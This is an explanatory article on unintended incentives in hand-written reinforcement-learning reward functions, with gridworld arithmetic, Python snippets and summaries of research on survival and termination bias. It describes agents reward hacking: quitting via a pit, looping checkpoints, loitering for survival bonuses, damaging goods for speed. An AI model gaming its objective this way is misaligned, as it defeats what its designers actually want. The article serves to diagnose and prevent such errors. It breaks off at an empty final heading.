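# Unintended incentives in reward functions written as code

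## What a reward program tells an agent to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Engineers use this method to train language models and programs that play board games or control robots and data-centre cooling. In much of this work, a short piece of code called the reward function computes the reward.

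The programmer has a purpose in mind, such as landing a craft between two flags, which the code captures with varying accuracy. To speed up learning or keep the agent from dawdling, the programmer often adds further terms, such as a small penalty at every step or a bonus at the end. Each term creates an incentive for some behaviour, and sometimes the behaviour that earns the most reward is one that nobody wanted. Collecting high reward through such behaviour is called reward hacking. A specification error is a feature of the reward function that ranks a worse behaviour above a better one.

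### States, actions and returns

The agent acts one step at a time in an environment, which during training is usually a simulator. At each step it receives a description of the current state, such as the positions of a robot and the objects around it, and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number for that step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode.

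Training does not try to make any single reward large. Its target is the return, the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the tenth step keeps 91 per cent of its value and one at the hundredth step keeps 37 per cent. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that γ is usually set below 1 to keep the sum finite when a run has no fixed end. γ can be 1 in tasks of fixed length, although many programmers still set it lower to favour early rewards.

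The environment or the policy usually involves chance, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different runs. Training is therefore designed to raise the expected return, which is the average return over those runs. A policy with the highest possible expected return is optimal. Training often stops short of an optimal policy, but it always pushes the policy toward higher expected return.

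### How an episode ends

An episode terminates when the task is over, because the robot has delivered its load or fallen down the stairs. A time limit truncates an episode when it cuts off a task that could have continued. The distinction matters because most learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, or the expected return from there onward. The algorithm counts the future as zero after termination, since no more reward can follow, but after truncation it should add its estimate of the rewards that the cut prevented.

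*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), the paper on a standard open-source library for reinforcement learning environments, uses a race over a fixed number of laps to illustrate the difference between terminating and truncating an episode. If the episode terminates at the finish line, a car that would crash just past the line loses no reward. If the episode is truncated there instead, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it earns somewhat less reward in the laps that count but finishes more safely.

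Pardo and colleagues showed that the handling of a time limit can change what an agent learns in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward. They let one agent see the remaining time and treated the limit as the end of the task. It learned to throw itself forward and fall as time ran out. For another agent, they treated the limit as truncation, a cutoff in a task that would otherwise continue. This agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, though its training episodes lasted only 200. The reward function was the same for both, so a reviewer has to read the ending conditions together with the reward code.

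Programmers often get this wrong. Older versions of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, signalled both endings with a single flag and put the cause in a side field that many users overlooked. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a common learning algorithm, handled the difference correctly. Newer versions return a separate flag for each ending. When a time limit is part of the task itself, as in a timed match, the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts reaching it as termination, and the agent then needs to observe how much time is left.

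### A reward function in Python

Suppose a warehouse robot has to put three parcels on a shelf. The episode terminates when all three are there, and a time limit truncates it after 200 steps. A programmer might write:

```python
STEP_PENALTY = 0.01
COMPLETION_BONUS = 2.0

def reward(state, action, next_state):
    # outcome reward: change in the number of parcels on the shelf
    r = next_state.shelved - state.shelved
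    r -= STEP_PENALTY              # step penalty
    if next_state.shelved == 3:
        r += COMPLETION_BONUS      # completion bonus
    return r
```

The first term, the outcome reward, measures what the designer wants achieved. The step penalty subtracts a fixed amount at every step, so a slow run scores lower than a quick one with the same result. The completion bonus is added once, when the task is finished. Each of the three lines looks sensible and describes a single step. The undiscounted returns of four possible runs are as follows.

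| Run | Outcome reward | Step penalties | Completion bonus | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves three parcels in 80 steps and cracks one | 3 | −0.8 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Shelves three parcels in 120 steps, all intact | 3 | −1.2 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Shelves two parcels, then stands still to step 200 | 2 | −2.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Stands still for 200 steps | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

The lower three rows are in the order the designer would choose, but the top row is in the wrong place. The program has no term for damage, so cracking a parcel doesn't lower the reward, and an agent that saves even one step by doing so scores higher. This preference for speed over intact goods results from how the rewards add up, not from a decision by the programmer.

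### Reward as a ranking of trajectories

A reward function ranks every possible trajectory by its return, and training moves the agent towards the top of that ranking. Only the ranking matters. Doubling every reward leaves it unchanged, but adding the same constant to the reward at every step can change it, because longer trajectories include the constant more times.

The discount factor also helps determine how runs are ranked. Suppose one run earns 1 at the first step and another earns 2 at step 101, with no other rewards. Without discounting, the second run is worth twice as much as the first. With γ = 0.99, it is worth 0.73 and ranks below the first. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the ranking by the reward function and discount factor together. A reviewer who sees only the code lacks the discount factor needed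 to determine the ranking.

The ranking also covers gambles, since a policy in an uncertain environment amounts to a probability distribution over trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues use a driving task with three outcomes: a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. Anyone would want this ranking if the outcomes were certain. However, a policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Driving scores higher than parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Although the crash penalty is five times as large as the reward for a safe drive, the reward function still favors driving at crash rates that no passenger would accept.

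A reward function is aligned when it ranks outcomes as its designer does. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the strict version of this condition, which is that the reward function must rank probability distributions over outcomes in the same order as the human stakeholder. The driving example passes this test only when outcomes are certain. Some common reward functions pass because their return has a plain meaning. In a game with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, the undiscounted expected return is the probability of winning, so a designer who wants wins doesn't need to check the reward values any further.

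There are rankings that no sum of step rewards can reproduce. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which ones a sum can express when each reward depends only on the latest step. Their first four conditions are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern for choice under risk:

- The designer can compare any two gambles, even if the verdict is a tie.
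- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.
- For any three outcomes, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth condition, which concerns time, is that placing the same step in front of two histories must scale the difference in their value by a discount factor, which may vary from step to step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) contains a related result that adds an additivity axiom to the classical four. A designer who judges a policy solely by its worst possible run violates the third condition, because mixing the same bad outcome into two gambles makes the designer rate them equally. No choice of rewards can make expected return match that designer's preferences.

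The warehouse error is more ordinary, because a suitable reward function existed and the programmer wrote a different one. An extra line that subtracts 2 for a cracked parcel would bring the first run down to 2.2 and put the four runs in the right order.

### Outcome rewards and shaping terms

A shaping term is a part of the reward that guides or speeds up learning but does not measure the outcome. A reward given only at the end of a long task is easy to write, but an agent that acts almost at random may never reach it, and current algorithms learn poorly from such rare signals. Programmers therefore add shaping terms to give the agent feedback during the task.

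Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents and judged that 13 of them shaped the reward and two more arguably did. The shaping included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. These terms describe how a good driver usually behaves, but they don't measure whether the trip went well. The lane-change penalty counts against a driver who moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and cite the field's two standard textbooks in support. They also warn that a shaping term can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent will ever reach, which is hard to see from a training curve.

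The code alone does not always show whether a term belongs to the outcome reward or is a shaping term. If the warehouse pays for robot time, and a hundred steps cost about as much as one shelved parcel is worth, then the step penalty of 0.01 measures a real cost and belongs to the outcome reward. If the programmer added it because early agents wandered about, it is a shaping term, and its size was chosen to make training easier. Likewise, the completion bonus measures an outcome if a complete order is worth more to the customer than three separate parcels; otherwise it is a shaping term. A useful test is whether the designer would still care about the term when judging a finished run. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the two parts separate in the code and reporting both returns, so that a rise in shaped return is not mistaken for progress on the task.

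### Programs and learned reward models

Not every reward comes from a program that someone wrote. A reward model is a function, commonly a neural network, that an algorithm fits to human judgements. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, describe the standard procedure. People look at pairs of trajectories and mark the one they prefer. The model assigns rewards to the steps of each trajectory and adds them up to R₁ and R₂, and the procedure takes the probability that a person prefers the first to be

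P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

An option whose total reward is 1 higher than the other's thus has a predicted 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The designer of a reward model supplies part of a ranking of runs, and the algorithm looks for step rewards that match it. Someone who writes a reward program chooses the step rewards, and the ranking they produce may be a surprise. Errors in a reward model come from the comparisons and the fit, and are not in any line of code. With a reward program, a reader can imagine a run, go through the code step by step, and add up the rewards the run would receive.

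Language models now write many reward programs. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes systems that turn a plain-language goal into executable Python, which domain experts often did by hand. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) lists several systems, including Text2Reward, Eureka and REvolve.

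### A gridworld for the arithmetic

A gridworld is a toy environment in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid. In a small gridworld, the effects of individual reward terms can be worked out by hand. In this example, the agent begins each episode at a start cell. At every step it moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, and its moves never fail. The goal is 10 steps from the start by the shortest route, and a pit is 2 steps from the start. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters the pit.

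The agent can also follow a 4-step loop that leaves the start, passes through a checkpoint and returns to the start. The checkpoint is off the shortest route to the goal. The loop is one-way, so the agent cannot step back and forth across the checkpoint. It receives any checkpoint bonus on entering the checkpoint. A time limit truncates the episode after 100 steps.

| Behaviour | Steps | Ending |
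|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 10 | Termination |
| Straight into the pit | 2 | Termination |
| Round the loop 25 times | 100 | Truncation |
| Standing still at the start | 100 | Truncation |

The designer wants the agent to reach the goal as soon as possible. A run that stays out of the pit without reaching the goal is worse than any run that reaches it, and a run that ends in the pit is worst. The return of a truncated run is the sum of its rewards up to step 100. The discount factor γ is 1 unless a calculation gives another value.

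## Step penalties, survival bonuses and completion bonuses

Step penalties and survival bonuses both add a fixed amount to the reward at every step, negative for a penalty and positive for a bonus. Their total therefore depends on how long the episode lasts, which the agent can influence in many tasks. In the gridworld, an episode can last from 2 to 100 steps. A step penalty gives the agent an incentive to shorten the episode, and a survival bonus gives it an incentive to prolong it, regardless of how the episode ends. Completion bonuses and failure penalties (amounts subtracted once when an episode ends badly) have to be large enough to outweigh that incentive.

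### Adding a constant to every reward

Take a trajectory of n steps with undiscounted return G, and add a constant k to every reward. The return becomes

G′ = G + k·n.

If all trajectories from a state have the same length n, adding a constant k to the reward at each step changes every return from that state by k·n. Expected returns change by the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the optimal policy do not change. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give this argument in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and note that it covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and tasks that never end. The argument also holds with discounting, because the added amount is then k·(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which still depends only on n.

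When lengths differ, the guarantee fails. Let an optimal policy have expected return J* and expected length L*, and let another policy have expected return J and expected length L. After the shift, the first policy leads the second by

(J* − J) + k·(L* − L).

If L* and L differ, some value of k makes this negative, and the original policy is no longer optimal. A guarantee that covers every constant therefore requires equal expected lengths. The only exception is a task where episode lengths vary purely by chance, for instance because a random event that the agent cannot influence ends the episode, since all policies then have the same expected length. If the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends, a large enough constant changes the best behaviour.

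To see how large is large enough, suppose the only reward in the gridworld is a completion bonus of 10, and a programmer then adds a constant to the reward at every step.

| Constant per step | Straight to the goal | Straight into the pit | Standing still to step 100 | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −10 | −4 | −200 | Pit |
| −1 | 0 | −2 | −100 | Goal |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Goal |
| +0.1 | 11 | 0.2 | 10 | Goal |
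| +0.2 | 12 | 0.4 | 20 | Standing still |

Reaching the goal directly still earns the highest return when the per-step constant is between −1.25 and about +0.11. The range is much narrower on the positive side because an agent that stands still receives the constant 90 more times than one that takes the direct route, while an agent that enters the pit receives it only 8 fewer times.

Constants can also enter a reward program by accident. Subtracting the average reward is a known way to speed up learning in tasks that never end. In a task with episodes, the same subtraction acts as a step penalty if the average is positive and as a survival bonus if it is negative.

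### Step penalties and the option of quitting

With a penalty of 1 per step and no other reward, taking the direct route to the goal returns −10, entering the pit returns −2, and standing still returns −100. The optimal policy is to enter the pit, which ends the episode soonest. The warehouse robot also had a step penalty, but it had no similar way to end the episode early.

A completion bonus B repairs the ranking once B − 10 is greater than −2, so any bonus above 8 makes the goal the best destination for an agent that always gets there. An agent early in training doesn't always get there. The gridworld's moves never fail, but a half-trained policy chooses many of them badly. Say it reaches the goal by the shortest route with probability p and otherwise wanders until the time limit, at a cost of 100. Trying for the goal beats entering the pit when

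p(B − 10) − 100(1 − p) > −2,

which simplifies to p > 98/(B + 90). A completion bonus of 10 requires a success rate above 0.98. A bonus of 50 requires 0.70, and one of 100 requires 0.52. For an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts, the bonus would have to exceed 890.

An unskilled agent may therefore learn to quit even though reaching the goal gives the highest return. If B = 50 and the agent succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, its attempts return 0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 100 = −93 on average, while entering the pit returns −2. The learning algorithm raises the probability of whatever did better, so the agent enters the pit more often and practises the route to the goal less. Its success rate is then unlikely to rise above 0.70, the point at which attempts would begin to return more than the pit on average. An agent that wanders at random is also likely to find a pit 2 steps away long before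 it finds a goal 10 steps away. Continued exploration can correct this, but the designer can't rely on it. A reviewer who compares only the best run of each kind (40 for the goal, −2 for the pit) will miss the problem and approve the reward function.

Only the ratio of the step penalty to the bonus matters here. A penalty of 0.01 with a bonus of 1 requires the same success rate as a penalty of 1 with a bonus of 100. A step penalty that looks negligible in the code can add up to a large total over a failed attempt.

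The same calculation is worth doing for the defaults in published code. MiniHack's *Reward Function*, a documentation page for a toolkit that builds tasks from the dungeon game NetHack, lists a reward of 1 for completing an episode and 0 for dying or aborting. The default penalty of 0.01 applies only to steps in which the game clock stands still, as when the agent walks into a wall, so dying early spares the agent only the penalties for those steps. If a user turns on the penalty for ordinary steps and leaves the reward for death at 0, an agent that dies early will score higher than one that survives longer without completing the episode, which is the same problem as the pit in the gridworld.

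### Survival bonuses and the option of never finishing

A survival bonus makes the opposite error possible. If the agent collects a bonus b at every step for ever, the discounted total is

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ).

A survival bonus of b = 0.1 per step, collected forever with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, is worth b/(1 − γ) = 10. An agent next to the goal can take the completion bonus and receive nothing afterwards, or stay away and keep collecting the survival bonus. Staying away earns more if the completion bonus is below 10. If the code also pays the survival bonus on the final step, this threshold falls to 9.9. The agent's distance from the goal doesn't change the threshold, because the agent earns the same survival bonuses on the way and faces the same choice when it arrives.

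The completion bonus needed to make finishing worthwhile depends heavily on the discount factor γ. An endless survival bonus of 0.1 per step is worth 1 at γ = 0.9, 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999. If an engineer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that the agent plans further ahead, a completion bonus of 20 is no longer enough to make finishing the better choice, even though the reward code hasn't changed. With no discounting and no time limit, the total survival bonus grows without bound, so no finite completion bonus can match it.

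A time limit caps the value of the survival bonuses only if the learning algorithm treats the limit as the end of the task. In the gridworld with γ = 0.99, standing still for 100 steps earns about 6.3 in survival bonuses. If the episode counts as terminated at that point, and the agent also receives the survival bonus on the final step, a completion bonus above about 5.9 sends the agent to the goal. If the episode counts as truncated, the algorithm adds its estimate of the bonuses beyond step 100, and the break-even point goes back up to 9.9. An agent offered a completion bonus of 8 therefore finishes if the limit counts as termination but loiters if it counts as truncation.

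### Failure penalties

The same sum determines how large a failure penalty has to be. A step penalty c that never stops adds up to c/(1 − γ). An agent that has found no way to succeed can avoid this total by failing at once and taking the failure penalty F, which gives it a higher return whenever F is smaller than c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that means any failure penalty below 10, or below 9.9 if the code also applies the step penalty on the final step.

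Without discounting, the cost that failure avoids is the step penalty multiplied by the number of steps left. In the gridworld at −1 per step, the pit saves 98 steps, so its penalty has to exceed 98 before running out the clock ranks above it. Putting all the terms together, let the goal take n steps, the quickest failure q steps and the time limit T steps. Trying for the goal beats deliberate failure when

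p > (c(T − q) − F) / (B + c(T − n)).

In code, this is a one-line check:

```python
def required_success_rate(c, B, F, n, q, T):
    # above this success rate, trying for the goal beats failing on purpose
    return (c * (T - q) - F) / (B + c * (T - n))
```

For the gridworld at −1 per step, the required success rates are as follows.

| Completion bonus | No failure penalty | Failure penalty of 50 | Failure penalty of 98 |
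|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | 0.53 | Above 0 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.48 | Above 0 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.34 | Above 0 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.25 | Above 0 |

A failure penalty has more effect on a weak agent than a completion bonus of similar size, because the agent receives the penalty every time it quits but the bonus only when it succeeds, which is rare early in training.

A failure penalty can also be too large. Suppose the step penalty is 0.01, the completion bonus is 1, and unsuccessful attempts end in the pit instead of at the time limit. An agent that stands still until the time limit gets a total reward of −1. With a failure penalty of 1, attempting the task gives a higher average reward than standing still once the agent succeeds in slightly more than 1 per cent of its attempts. With a penalty of 10, it has to succeed in 83 per cent of them. Until it does, standing still is the best available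 policy, so a designer who raises the penalty as a precaution can get an agent that never leaves the start cell.

### Step terms that nobody wrote

Some of the clearest measurements of these effects come from adversarial imitation learning, where the programmers had not meant to reward or penalise the passing of time. The agent has recordings of an expert instead of a reward function. A neural network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output D, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, and a formula turns D into a reward. In GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a widely used method of this kind, a common formula is −log(1 − D), which is always positive. Another is log D, which is always negative. With either formula, the agent receives nothing after the episode ends.

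*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the positive formula works as a survival bonus, using an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A second trajectory goes back to the first state once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48 for the two expert steps (in base-10 logarithms) and almost none for the backward step, which the expert never took. With γ = 0.99, the expert's trajectory returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06, because the detour collects the first reward twice. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the second, but in this example it is 63 per cent.

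In a further experiment, the researchers removed imitation by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that the agent received the same positive reward at every step whatever it did. They trained it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with no demonstrations and no information about moving forward. It still reached episode rewards of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Falling ends a Hopper episode, so a constant reward for each step teaches the robot to stay upright. Much of what had looked like successful imitation on such tasks could have come from the reward being positive.

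The same formula did badly on tasks that reward speed. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to touch a chosen block, or push one block against another, in as few frames as possible. With 600 human demonstrations and the positive formula, the agent failed completely. To fix this, they stopped treating the end of an episode as worth zero. They added an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If that reward is a, ending the episode is worth γa/(1 − γ), so the end and the steps before it are valued on the same scale. With this change, the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

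In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) named the two tendencies survival bias, where positive rewards encourage long episodes, and termination bias, where negative rewards encourage short ones. They tested both in five small gridworlds, using 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each as demonstrations. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the other three, the episode can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, reaching either the goal or a patch of lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates over three training runs with 20 test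 episodes each.

| Reward per step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned: −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive, constant: +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, learned: log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, constant: −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Either sign, learned: log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

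The two constant rows are a survival bonus and a step penalty. The bonus produced no successes in any task, and in all five tasks the agents trained on the learned positive reward let their episodes run to the time limit. Agents trained on the penalty solved Empty perfectly without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode early in that task. They never succeeded in RedBlueDoors, as one would expect when opening the blue door straight away ends the episode sooner than opening both. For GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues give a success rate of 0.38 in their results and 0.25 in their discussion. They attribute the lower figure to the agent running to the nearest door, which is red one time in four.

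A short calculation in the same paper explains the rows of zeros. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for an expert action and 0 for any other. The agent can follow the expert up to the last step and then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. This earns more than finishing when γ is above about 0.618, the point where γ = 1 − γ², and practical values are nearly always higher. If a wrong action gives −R instead of 0, alternating earns less than finishing at every discount factor. A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly causes the same problem in hand-written code.

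The two groups disagree about rewards that can take either sign. Jena and colleagues call them unbiased, and in their gridworlds these rewards did at least as well as every alternative. Kostrikov and colleagues object that early in training the discriminator easily identifies the agent's clumsy steps, so nearly all rewards start out negative, and agents learn to end the episode before they have learned anything else. This objection concerns tasks like Hopper, where a short episode is a failure. Jena and colleagues tested only tasks that can be completed, so their results don't rule out this problem.

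Jena and colleagues also tested their own reimplementation of the absorbing-state remedy, and it succeeded in only 26 per cent of GoToDoor episodes. They attribute this to the remedy treating all endings as one state, so that opening the wrong door can look as good as opening the right one. The evidence is thin, because they ran only three training runs per condition and used a different learning algorithm from the original. But the explanation applies equally to a handwritten reward function that gives the same amount whenever an episode ends, since it rewards falling into a pit as much as reaching the goal.

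### The EarlyTerm test environments

Termination and survival bias are easy to test for. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from human data, includes two environments that do this. Each has three states and a limit of ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states or enter the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the best policy is to keep moving between the first two states. EarlyTerm− differs only in that every reward is 2 lower, at −1, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible.

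Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times for 500,000 steps, including three public implementations of GAIL. Two of these matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. All three implement the same published method, so someone who tested only one on one kind of task could have drawn the wrong conclusion about it. An agent that fails one of these environments and passes the other has a built-in bias toward shorter or longer episodes, so its scores on any task with variable length are suspect.

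In both environments, some runs of a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons matched the expert, and others did no better than chance. Freire and colleagues attribute this to the implementation, which compared segments of equal length and ignored episodes ending early. Every step in these environments gives the same reward, so the comparisons contained no information and the model kept its initial values.

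The problem goes beyond that implementation. The standard formula for a reward model predicts a person's choice between two segments of behavior from the difference between their summed rewards. If both segments have the same number of steps, a constant added to every step cancels out, so no amount of this comparison data can determine the constant. Yet the constant can determine whether finishing the task maximizes the agent's reward. Knox and colleagues report that this affected their experiments dramatically. In gridworlds with episodes of varying length, they found that the standard model performed catastrophically without a correction, with both real and simulated human preferences.

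*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one correction, continuing every finished episode with steps in an absorbing state that give a reward of 0. This gives the constant a fixed reference point. Another common practice is to force all episodes to the same length, which makes the constant harmless. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) instead set either the lowest or the highest estimated return to 0 by convention, so that all estimates have the same sign. In a task that can end early, the first option amounts to a survival bonus and the second to a step penalty.

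### An idealised agent and its own end

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent maximising expected reward values death exactly as it would value an absorbing state with a reward of 0 at every step, even if nobody writes that 0 into the model. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. In their environments, the probabilities of all possible next observations may add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability of dying at that step.

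Two theorems follow. If all rewards are bounded and non-negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, because death is worth 0 and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are bounded and negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. The gridworld with a step penalty and no bonus is an example of the second case.

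The theorems make strong assumptions. The agent must know the true probabilities of its environment and choose perfectly, death must be certain and immediate, and at least one action must have a nonzero value. The theorems don't apply to rewards of mixed sign, which most reward programs produce and for which the break-even calculations are needed. The reversal also disappears if the designer represents death as an explicit state whose reward shifts along with all the others.

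An agent that has to learn about its environment can behave differently. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, becomes increasingly confident that it will survive, even in a dangerous world, because it only observes histories in which it has not died. They note that all these agents are incomputable and that real ones may differ. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, which would lead an agent to shut itself down once it was able to, but acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

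### Choosing the magnitudes

In Knox's outline of good practice, the reward designer picks the few outcome variables that separate success from failure, combines them in a simple formula, and adjusts the numbers until the formula ranks uncertain outcomes as the designer would. The arithmetic above gives details of the second step for terms that depend on how long an episode lasts and how it ends.

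1. List every way an episode can end, including the time limit, and write down what the code pays in each case. An ending that the code doesn't mention pays 0, and 0 may be the best offer available.

2. Decide which discount factor to calculate with. Knox distinguishes the discount factor that defines the task from the one that the learning algorithm uses. He recommends no discounting in the definition of a task with episodes, and reports that algorithms in the deep learning papers he has seen use at most 0.999 and usually at most 0.99. The first value shows what the designer has asked for, and the second shows what training will favour. The ranking should come out right under both.

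3. Fix the completion bonus at 1 and express everything else relative to it. Set the step penalty so that its total over the longest permitted episode is no more than the bonus, unless a slow success really is worth less than nothing. In the gridworld this gives a step penalty of 0.01.

4. Leave out the survival bonus if staying in the episode has no value of its own. If it does, as with a robot that should remain upright, keep the total survival bonus from any point onward below the completion bonus. That total is b/(1 − γ), or b times the remaining steps when there is no discounting and the time limit ends the task.

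5. Set the failure penalty just above the cost that failing avoids, which is c/(1 − γ) or c times the remaining steps. The gridworld needs more than 0.98, so 1 will do. Go higher only if the failure is worse than that in its own right, and then work out how often an attempt has to succeed before it beats doing nothing.

6. Measure how often an untrained agent reaches the goal, and compare that with the required success rate. If it falls short, lower the step penalty or raise the failure penalty before raising the completion bonus. Starting some episodes close to the goal also helps, since it raises the success rate without changing the reward at all.

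7. Repeat the calculation whenever the time limit, the discount factor or the distance to the goal changes.

With a step penalty of 0.01, a completion bonus of 1 and a failure penalty of 1, the undiscounted return in the gridworld is 0.90 for the direct route, at least 0 for any run that reaches the goal, −1 for standing still or going round the loop, and −1.02 for the quickest fall into the pit. This is the order the designer wanted. The order is the same at γ = 0.99, where the pit returns about −1.01 and endless waiting returns −1. At γ = 0.999, endless waiting returns −10 if the time limit counts as truncation, so an agent that has not yet found the goal gets a higher return by falling into the pit.

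## Bonuses for progress and subgoals

A bonus for reaching a checkpoint or moving closer to the goal is usually a shaping term, meant to guide the agent toward completing the task. The agent pursues the bonus instead when collecting it earns more than finishing the task promptly. This usually happens because the agent can return to an earlier state and collect the bonus again.

### Cycles with a positive total

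A cycle is a sequence of steps that ends in the state where it began. The clock doesn't count as part of the state, since otherwise no state would recur. The test for a progress bonus is to add up all the rewards around each cycle, including penalties. If any total is positive, the bonus fails, because the agent gains by repeating that cycle. A survival bonus on its own fails because standing still is a cycle of one step that earns a reward.

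Suppose the gridworld's reward function gives 1 for each pass through the checkpoint and 10 at the goal, with no step penalty. One lap of the loop takes 4 steps and brings the agent back to the start with a gain of 1. Going straight to the goal earns 10. Doing 22 laps and then going to the goal takes 98 steps and earns 32. A larger reward at the goal doesn't remove the incentive to loop, because it adds the same amount to both runs.

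An agent that cannot observe the time may never reach the goal. If it always makes the same choice at the start cell, it either goes straight to the goal for a total reward of 10 or circles until the time limit for a total of 25. Circling still earns more if the limit counts as truncation and γ is 0.99, since endless laps are then worth about 25 and the direct route 9.1.

The obvious remedy is a step penalty that makes a lap unprofitable.

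| | No step penalty | Penalty of 0.25 | Penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 10 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 22 laps, then the goal | 32 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| 25 laps | 25 | 0 | −5.0 |
| Straight into the pit | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Standing still to step 100 | 0 | −25 | −30 |
| Success rate at which trying for the goal beats the pit | Above 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

A penalty of 0.25 removes the profit from a lap, but the direct route then only ties with the 22-lap run. If failed attempts run to the time limit without passing the checkpoint, the break-even formula for the pit gives a required success rate of about 75 per cent. An agent that succeeds less often does better by falling into the pit, or slightly better still by circling for a return of 0 if it has already mastered the loop. A penalty of 0.3 makes the direct route clearly the best but raises the required success rate to 79 per cent.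 With that penalty, making the pit worse than running out the clock would require a failure penalty above 29.4, nearly three times the completion bonus.

A reviewer who checked the terms one at a time would probably approve all of them. The checkpoint bonus is a tenth of the completion bonus, and the step penalty is a quarter of the checkpoint bonus. The faults appear only in the totals for whole runs, so changing one term means checking the others again.

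In a small environment, a program can search for cycles with a positive total reward. The Bellman–Ford algorithm is a standard way to find cycles with a negative total in a graph, so it finds the positive ones if the programmer reverses the sign of every reward. For a large simulator, a reviewer can check, for each positive term, whether the agent can make its condition true, undo it and make it true again, and how much reward the agent loses by undoing it.

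### Three documented cases

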